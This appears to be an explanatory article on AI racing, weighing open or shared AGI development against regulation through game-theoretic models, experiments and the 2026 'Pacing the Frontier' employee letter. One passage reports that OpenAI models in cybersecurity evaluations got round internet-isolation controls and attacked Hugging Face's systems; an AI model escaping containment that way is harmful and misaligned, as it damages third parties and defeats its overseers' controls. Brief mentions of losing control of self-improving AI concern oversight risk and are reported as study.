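# Shared, open AGI development compared with regulation as a way to reduce racing

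## The two remedies for an AI race

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states try to reach some level of artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. The contestants are frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable models or ones close to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. Such rivalry can be harmless, and in most industries it gets customers better products. People who work on AI safety worry about "racing" in a narrower sense, in which a developer gives up safety work or caution to reach a capability before someone else.

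People who want less racing have proposed two broad remedies. One is to share the work, so that developers have less to gain from beating each other. The other is to regulate every developer, so that nobody gains by skipping safety work. Both range from mild to drastic, and their most drastic versions overlap.

A small example shows what either remedy has to fix. Suppose that companies A and B have each just finished training a similar model, and that each would like to spend three more months testing it. If both test, they split the market and accidents are rare. If one tests while the other releases at once, the early one takes most of the customers. If both release at once, they split the market again, but with untested products and a real chance of an expensive failure. Here are some rough values for those outcomes, with the risk of accidents already counted in:

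| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases at once | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. So A releases, no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the whole industry.

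The example assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but admitted that it may be false, because a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and wait for the regulations to settle. They offered their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, not as a forecast.

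### The problem as developers' own staff describe it

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development.

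The signatories asked for the option to pause, so *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates their request by describing it as a call to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

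The timing was due to a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, got round the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research institute, later found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

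The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved by a GitHub user on the first day, lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number of signatures later reached 1,386. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post by thezvi, reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. It also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. The letter is therefore good evidence about a senior and safety-minded minority, but not about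 the industry as a whole.

Signing did not mean agreement either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Seventy signatories had left public comments by the first evening, and they pull in several directions:

- On urgency, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
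- On who should act, Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now.
- On the danger of the cure, Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many slowdown proposals put control of AI into a few hands, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was firmly against regulatory capture, where companies bend the rules to their own advantage.

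From outside, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the whole text soft-pedalled the risk of extinction.

Nearly all of them believe that nobody can slow down alone. That belief deserves some caution because it is also a comfortable one for a company to hold. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. By November, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company stuck in the dilemma would behave like that, but so would one whose calls for restraint were for show.

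The belief may also be partly wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese, and the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear. But developers act on what they believe about their rivals, so even a mistaken belief can keep a race going.

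### Forms of sharing

"Sharing" covers arrangements that commit the participants to very different degrees.

Open publication commits companies least. A company that publishes its research or releases open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, cannot take the release back. But it has no duty to release its next model, and the people who download this one owe it nothing. Many in the industry like this kind of sharing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* observed that the companies whose staff signed the pacing letter had championed openness only days before. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic was an exception, since it did not sign the July letter supporting open weights and published its own position instead. In it, Amodei warned of misuse and of authoritarian governments overtaking the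 United States, but denied that the company had ever advocated a ban.

Shared tools and computing power tie developers together a little more, since somebody has to maintain them and users come to depend on them. Examples include common software libraries, publicly funded computing clusters and test suites. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cites results from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI runs its own models on the same test. A common test makes results comparable but does not require anyone to act on a bad result.

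With pooled research, rivals promise in advance to share certain results with each other. This mutual promise is new, and it tempts each rival to take more than it gives. States can pool research too. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, lists shared AI research among the things Washington and Beijing might agree on.

A joint project goes further by having one organisation, owned or overseen by several states or companies, develop frontier AI for its members. In the weaker version, members may also continue their own frontier work. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, often take this form. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe argued that middle powers should pool their computing budgets and experts because they cannot build rival frontier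 models alone. He estimated that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. Such a project might give its members a voice in setting standards and checking compliance, but American and Chinese developers would remain as free to race as before.

The stronger version of sharing adds exclusivity, a duty not to train frontier models outside the joint project. This duty may apply only to members or to everyone. If it applies to everyone, somebody has to forbid outsiders from competing and catch those who try, so the most binding form of sharing includes severe regulation.

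### Forms of regulation

The mildest regulations are disclosure and audit duties, which require a developer to report what it is building, how it tests and what went wrong, or to let outsiders check, but leave it free to build and release what it likes. Companies sometimes do some of this voluntarily. thezvi's *AI #196* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text during their initial training, called on other companies to do the same, and suggested using the numbers to measure the pace of progress. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for audits, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* explained that it creates no enforceable requirement.

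A safety floor is the minimum safety work that a rule requires of every developer it binds. In the example, a law requiring three months of testing would be a floor. A floor's effect depends on whether it applies to release or also to training. A rule about release lets a company keep building more capable models while the finished ones wait, and ChinaTalk declined to call that pacing because capabilities grow as fast as before. In his comment on the letter, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced systems may move into private use, where no independent person can examine them. thezvi favoured a floor that also covers training, so that a company that fails its safety tests must stop frontier training until it can pass.

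Under licensing, a developer must wait for official approval, whereas under a floor it may proceed once it has met the standard. The United States drifted towards something like licensing in the summer of 2026 without passing a licensing law. Nolan described how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. She also described the process as having few rules and little transparency. That weakens its effect on racing, because a developer cannot plan around a standard it has never seen.

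The most demanding rules limit training itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. One country can do that alone, and the paper suggested that the United States might start with domestic limits and extend them abroad later. A treaty would cover several countries from the start. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in Canadian parliamentary testimony (openparliament.ca) that intervention should target the supply of computer chips, because the race cannot continue at anything like its present speed if nobody can get very large stocks of them. Prohibition goes further than limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to the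 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

### Shared is not the same as open

"Shared" describes who does the work or owns the result, and "open" describes who can see and use it, though people often use the words interchangeably. A company that trains a model alone and then publishes the weights has made the model open without sharing its development. If five governments build a model together and keep the weights secret, the project is shared but not open. The difference matters for racing because open release narrows the capability gap, the distance between the leading developer and the next one, for everybody at once. A secret joint project closes the gap among its members but may widen it for everyone else.

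"Bottom-up" and "from above" are the ends of a scale, and most proposals fall somewhere along it, though people tend to treat sharing as the first and regulation as the second. An engineer who publishes code is near the bottom-up end. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, which starts with outside evaluators inside the companies and works towards shared standards, is further along, as is the international standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which legislators treat the race between companies as a reason for law, is near the other end. A measure can also move along the scale over time. Miailhe in The Korea Times recalled that the Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and that the binding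 Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

### How to judge a measure

The useful question about any of these measures, shared or imposed, is whether it changes what a self-interested developer would do.

If A and B publicly promise to test for three months and nothing else changes, the numbers in the table stay the same and both companies still do better by releasing early. If a regulator instead fines any company that skips the testing, and the fine costs it 2, releasing early brings 2 instead of 4 when the other company tests, and 0 instead of 2 when it does not. Testing is then the better choice in both cases. Sharing can have the same effect. If A and B agree to split all their profits equally, a lone early release brings each of them 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets when both test, and testing is again the better choice whatever the other company does.

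Both remedies depend on somebody carrying them out. The gain from releasing early is 1 in either column, so the expected fine has to be more than 1 to deter it. With a fine of 2, the regulator has to catch more than half of the offenders.

Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. A larger shared gain raises the 3. Less exposure for a company that is cautious alone raises the 1. A smaller advantage from exploiting a cautious rival lowers the 4, and a larger shared loss when everyone rushes lowers the 2. The fifth is trust, which makes no difference with the table's current numbers because A does better by releasing even if it is certain that B will test. If some measure lowered the 4 to 2.5, A would prefer to test if B tests and to release if B releases. It should then test whenever it puts the chance of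 B testing above two thirds.

Schulman signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that everyone else wants it. Based on the numbers above, a letter like this can make coordination possible only after something else has reduced the reward for going first.

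Real developers care about more than profit. Askell and her co-authors assumed that companies seek only profit in order to study a kind of worst case. They did not find this assumption plausible, and they warned that treating companies this way can make them behave this way. Still, a measure that works on a purely self-interested developer will usually work on a conscientious one too, but the reverse does not hold.

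## Why competing developers cut safety

The two companies in the earlier example could either test for three months or release at once. A real developer can also cut its planned testing a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a matter of degree and works out how much competing teams would choose. Much of the later theory of AI races builds on or challenges this model.

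### A race between teams

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 0.7 and safety of 0.4 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker but more reckless team with a capability of 0.5 and safety of 0.1, which scores 0.4.

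The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so in that example the chance of disaster is 90%. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

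The lower the maximum capability µ is, the more a team gains by cutting safety. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so the extra 1 seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, the extra 1 outweighs any difference in capability.

Each team picks the s that serves it best given what the others pick, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. To find s, imagine that one team shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety:

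- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. The loss is therefore ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from further cuts equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team benefits from cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety.

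When µ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams at the same enmity, the chance is 50%, and it falls to zero if their enmity is 0.5. The zero is unrealistic, because the model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it wants to, and nobody yet knows how to do that with AGI. But the direction and size of the drop are informative.

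Cutting safety leaves the teams themselves worse off. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. If only one team took full precautions, it would win one race in eight and have an expected payoff of 0.125.

### When teams know who is ahead

If everyone instead knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. How careful it can be depends on its lead over the runner-up, the capability gap Δ.

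Suppose the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.2. Its AI would then work at most 20% of the time, so winning would be worth at most 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets half the value of an AI that works 40% of the time, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1.

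Averaging over all the gaps that chance might produce gives the overall risk. Armstrong and colleagues also solved an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams gamble while the strong ones take more care. With µ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
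| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest state in every row. This surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who called it the curse of too much information. They also write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. That is too strong, because at an enmity of 0.5 the risk is lower when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only about itself. The ranking also depends on µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the risk is 33% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public.

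### What changes the risk

Five factors in the model influence how much teams cut safety: the number of teams, their enmity, the capability gap, what the teams know, and how much speed they gain by cutting safety. A safety floor instead directly limits how low teams can set their safety level, s.

Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured encouraging groups to merge. However, more teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner among five teams is seldom weak.

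Less enmity always reduces the risk. Suggested ways for groups to reduce enmity include building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and joining in one project. The equal profit split in the earlier example is an extreme version of this approach. A company that gets the same share of the profits no matter who wins has an enmity of 0, at least financially, and gains nothing by cutting safety.

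A developer with a large lead can be more careful. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. Releasing a model openly narrows the lead, so in this setting it raises the risk unless it also reduces enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology mostly determines how much speed a team can gain by cutting safety, and that the best hope was to steer research towards approaches where recklessness brings little reward. Quicker safety tests should also help, since a developer that skips a one-day test gains only a day.

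That leaves information, which is the lever people have argued about most.

### Why a later model disagrees about information

In the 2013 model, a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) considered this too extreme, because luck and decisions about where to spend resources also affect who wins. In their two-player model, a higher score only makes a player more likely to win, and the decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much more likely. A player whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 62% when m is 5, and 99% when m is 50. If m is infinite, the model becomes the 2013 model.

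Public knowledge of capabilities leads players to compete less when they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners when they learn they are close. In a very decisive race, the harm in close contests outweighs the benefit in uneven ones, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners gives less advantage, and players who know they are far apart take many more precautions. Players who know only their own capability respond less, because they don't know that the race is nearly decided. In one set of simulations, with µ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above 6.

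The two models agree that total ignorance is the safest condition, or at least no worse than the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The finding has little practical use now that frontier developers run their AI models on the same public tests and can see roughly where they stand. They can still choose whether to make more of this knowledge public, for example by publishing training figures, as OpenAI suggested. Publishing them looks risky in a very decisive race between close rivals and helpful in a less decisive one.

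Emery and colleagues suggested that the AI race is more decisive if developers can reach advanced AI by adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if they still have to search for the right algorithm. Nobody has measured how decisive the race is, and this probably changes over time.

An extension of the race model drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can do damage. If progress is gradual, the runner-up has a powerful system too, and its precautions also matter. This makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker players who have cut more corners, and because each player can now free-ride on the other's safety work. In a race where neither player knows its own or the other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and both are already skimping on safety, counting their precautions equally halves the precautions each one takes. A remedy that restrained only the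 leader would not address the risk from the runner-up.

Both models still have a single winner. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, observed that most models of AI races focus on winner-takes-all contests, although open and proprietary AI models might coexist and serve different customers. They listed as an open question how shared safety infrastructure affects companies' willingness to pursue risky capabilities. So the theory supports the idea that lower enmity reduces risk, but it is much less informative about whether any particular form of sharing lowers enmity.

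### The race as an experiment

These models describe players who calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people would do. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each one to act as a company racing the other to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

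In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company that was further ahead at the end got a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

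In a nine-round race with the 90% cap, a small lead is worth a lot, but an all-out race leaves both companies much worse off. If both always choose Safe, each ends up with 59. If one chooses Unsafe just once, it takes the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, so it can expect about 99, and the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90% than with 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured separately with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe about equally often with the two caps, and their taste for risk did not detectably predict their choices. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common with the 10% cap, which the researchers added after seeing the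 first results.

The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest regression that includes this factor, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regressions, people who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely statistically significant when the regression controls for each person's opening move (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the participant had chosen Unsafe, people who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. These factors explain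 only a small part of why people chose as they did. The researchers settled on these analyses after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm the findings.

The experiment also lacks a comparison group without a rival. Every participant was in a race with the same prize, and only the cap on the risk varied. The results therefore show that people in a race respond to each other, but not that racing made them take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han's recommendation from the experiment, to reduce competitive pressure, is plausible but untested.

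### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) ran the two-player game with seven language models in place of people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%) chose it less often, while three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

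GPT-5.4-nano came close to human behaviour on this measure, but its choices were not driven in the same way. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. People also varied far more in their behaviour than most of the models did.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, which bear on Armstrong and colleagues' claim that extra teams add danger. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and falling behind had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This pattern is a poor guide to how races work in general, because changing a sentence of the prompt reversed it.

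There is also some doubt about whether such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17%. Larger models may well do better, but these results are a reason not to substitute simulated races for studies of people.

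Neither version of the game is a good guide to the size of the problem at real AI companies, because the experimenters chose the value of the prize and the speed a player could gain by being unsafe, and nobody knows either quantity for the real race. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, while an accident with a frontier model could hurt everyone. The players could not negotiate or sign an agreement, and they had no regulator. They also had no staff who might object, unlike the companies whose employees signed the July letter. The human experiment does suggest a plausible mechanism, in which one developer's shortcut makes the next developer's more likely.

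### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

So far, cutting safety has been in each developer's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this, mainly in relation to states. They begin with the case for racing, which rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
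- A country's security depends on who gets this advantage.
- Other countries are racing or soon will be.

With these assumptions the race is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between companies A and B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise a state's payoffs in three steps:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
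| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff is lower when both developers race because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. Even if technical research gets AI systems to do what their developers intend, a state could still misuse AGI to dominate others, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it first. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and institutions, which are slow to build. Racing also hurts safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. Testing a model for danger is also of little use if the developer feels unable to stop when the model fails.

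Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, so slowing AI also slows the work that would make it safe. This is a fair point about technical research, but it does not apply to treaties and institutions.

The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may be unable to dominate anyone. A rival that is only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, so a decisive advantage would require a very long lead. Long leads are hard to keep when spies can steal a model, and a rival that expects to lose might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. If the leader tries to extend its lead by letting AI systems improve themselves rapidly, it is also more likely to lose control of them.

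Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, which is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in every case. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both bring 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. Racing is never worse, so a government that fears its rival might race would still race.

Only the final step changes that, by raising to 5 the payoff when neither side races, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might also make war less likely. The result is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The argument explains well why states should want to cooperate, but it is weaker on whether they can, because this step assumes that worthwhile cooperation is available instead of showing it.

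How much a state must trust its rival before holding back still depends on the exact payoffs. With the payoffs in the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be more than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, which is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from their argument how much trust is enough.

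They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. A state that races makes its rivals more likely to race, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights. This argument is more convincing for states than for companies, given what the companies' employees wrote in the July 2026 letter.

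A third possibility, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote, is that human extinction would be much worse for a state than a rival's victory. If a race makes extinction likely enough, a state does better to let its rival win than to join in. Game theorists call this situation chicken if each state still prefers racing alone to any other outcome. Each side wants the other to give way, and may try to look too committed to stop. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is a race with an enmity below 1 in which skimping on safety is very dangerous.

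Which game a developer is in may depend on the risk. If a company releases a chatbot with too little testing, its customers and the public bear most of the damage, so the company has good reason to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it builds something that could kill everyone, its own staff and owners are among the potential victims, so it has a selfish reason to want mutual restraint if it believes in the danger. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will behave as if the first row of the table were correct, and its rivals have to plan for that.

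### Why the answer changes the remedy

In a prisoner's dilemma like the one between companies A and B, the payoffs have to change, because promises and open letters are not enough to keep developers from cutting safety. A fine, a binding profit split, or repeated dealings between the same developers can change them.

In an assurance game, developers already want to hold back if the others do, so they need good evidence that the others will. A public commitment can help if rivals find it credible. Inspections can help even without penalties, because a developer that sees its rivals keeping to the deal does not want to break it. Convincing a sceptical rival that the dangers are real also helps, because it changes which game the rival thinks it is playing.

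In the two race models, the information that makes races more dangerous is about rivals' capabilities. Developers in an assurance game need to know about each other's conduct, which an inspector could check without revealing capabilities. For example, the inspector could confirm that a company has stopped a training run without telling its rivals how good the half-trained model is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many ways of checking compliance could accidentally reveal sensitive information, and that designing methods to minimize this is a central research problem. If the leading developers are close together and the race is decisive, an inspection that revealed their capabilities could make them cut safety further.

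If developers mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a game in which assurances are enough, the careful ones lose their place to the careless ones. If they make the opposite mistake and build an enforcement system, they pay for inspectors and penalties they don't need, and somebody gains powers over the industry that may be hard to take back.

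## What open release does to the race

A developer can publish its model without a treaty, a partner or a new law. Supporters of openness think this gives everyone less reason to race, because there is less to win and less to fear from losing. Critics reply that it also helps rivals catch up, so any developer that takes care risks falling behind. In the 2013 race model, the first effect corresponds to lower enmity between developers, and the second to a smaller gap between the leader and the runner-up.

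### The case for giving everyone the technology

A company or state that loses the race to AGI could lose its profits, its access to the technology and, if the winner is hostile, its security. Open release would ease all three worries, because the loser could run the winning system, build on it, sell services around it and use it in its own defence. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) quotes Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, making a similar argument that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower.

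In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is mostly concerned about exclusion. He wrote that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and on what. His example was an Anthropic policy that could make its product's answers worse, without telling them, for users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Exclusion can also add competitors to the race, because a university, company or country that depends on a rival's permission has a reason to build its own frontier model.

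Konwinski's other main argument is that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks AI needs the same. Bostrom suggested that outsiders might help with safety in particular, because a developer gets constant feedback on what its AI can do but much less on whether the AI is safe, which makes it easier for the developer to fool itself about safety. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's blind spots, and they may care more about the public good. Some of this work requires the weights themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its research into model transparency depends on them.

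Konwinski wanted a research commons with enough computing power, public money and donations for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He was not asking companies to publish everything. He compared the commons to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison supports his claims about innovation better than it supports any claim that openness reduces racing, because companies competed fiercely to build products on those protocols.

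Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads the decentralised-AI company SingularityNET, argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that an open and decentralised network is the best way to avoid a catastrophe. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026), which includes a summary of one of his talks, describes AI that learns from its user's own data and runs on personal devices or a peer-to-peer network, with digital tokens used to coordinate contributors. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel says that, given the geopolitical situation, such a network is probably safer than AI that a big company or government laboratory keeps as secure as it realistically can.

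In the second of these posts, Goertzel discusses a weakness in his own plan. Anyone can "fork" an open network, meaning copy it and run a changed version outside the original's rules. A group in a hurry could therefore copy the technology without its safeguards. Goertzel proposes a cryptographic way to make forking harder. If it works, the network will be safer but less open in the way that matters to people who fear exclusion, because they will no longer be able to take the technology and leave.

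Goertzel does not expect openness to end the race either. Koetsier's *Global Superintelligence Arms Race* reports that Goertzel sees four contenders for AGI: US government interests, the big American technology companies, China, and open-source communities. On this view, open developers are also trying to reach AGI first.

### Why Bostrom expected a tighter race

Bostrom, who also developed the 2013 race model with two others, considers in a 2017 journal paper what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. They would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the frontier, with smaller gaps between them.

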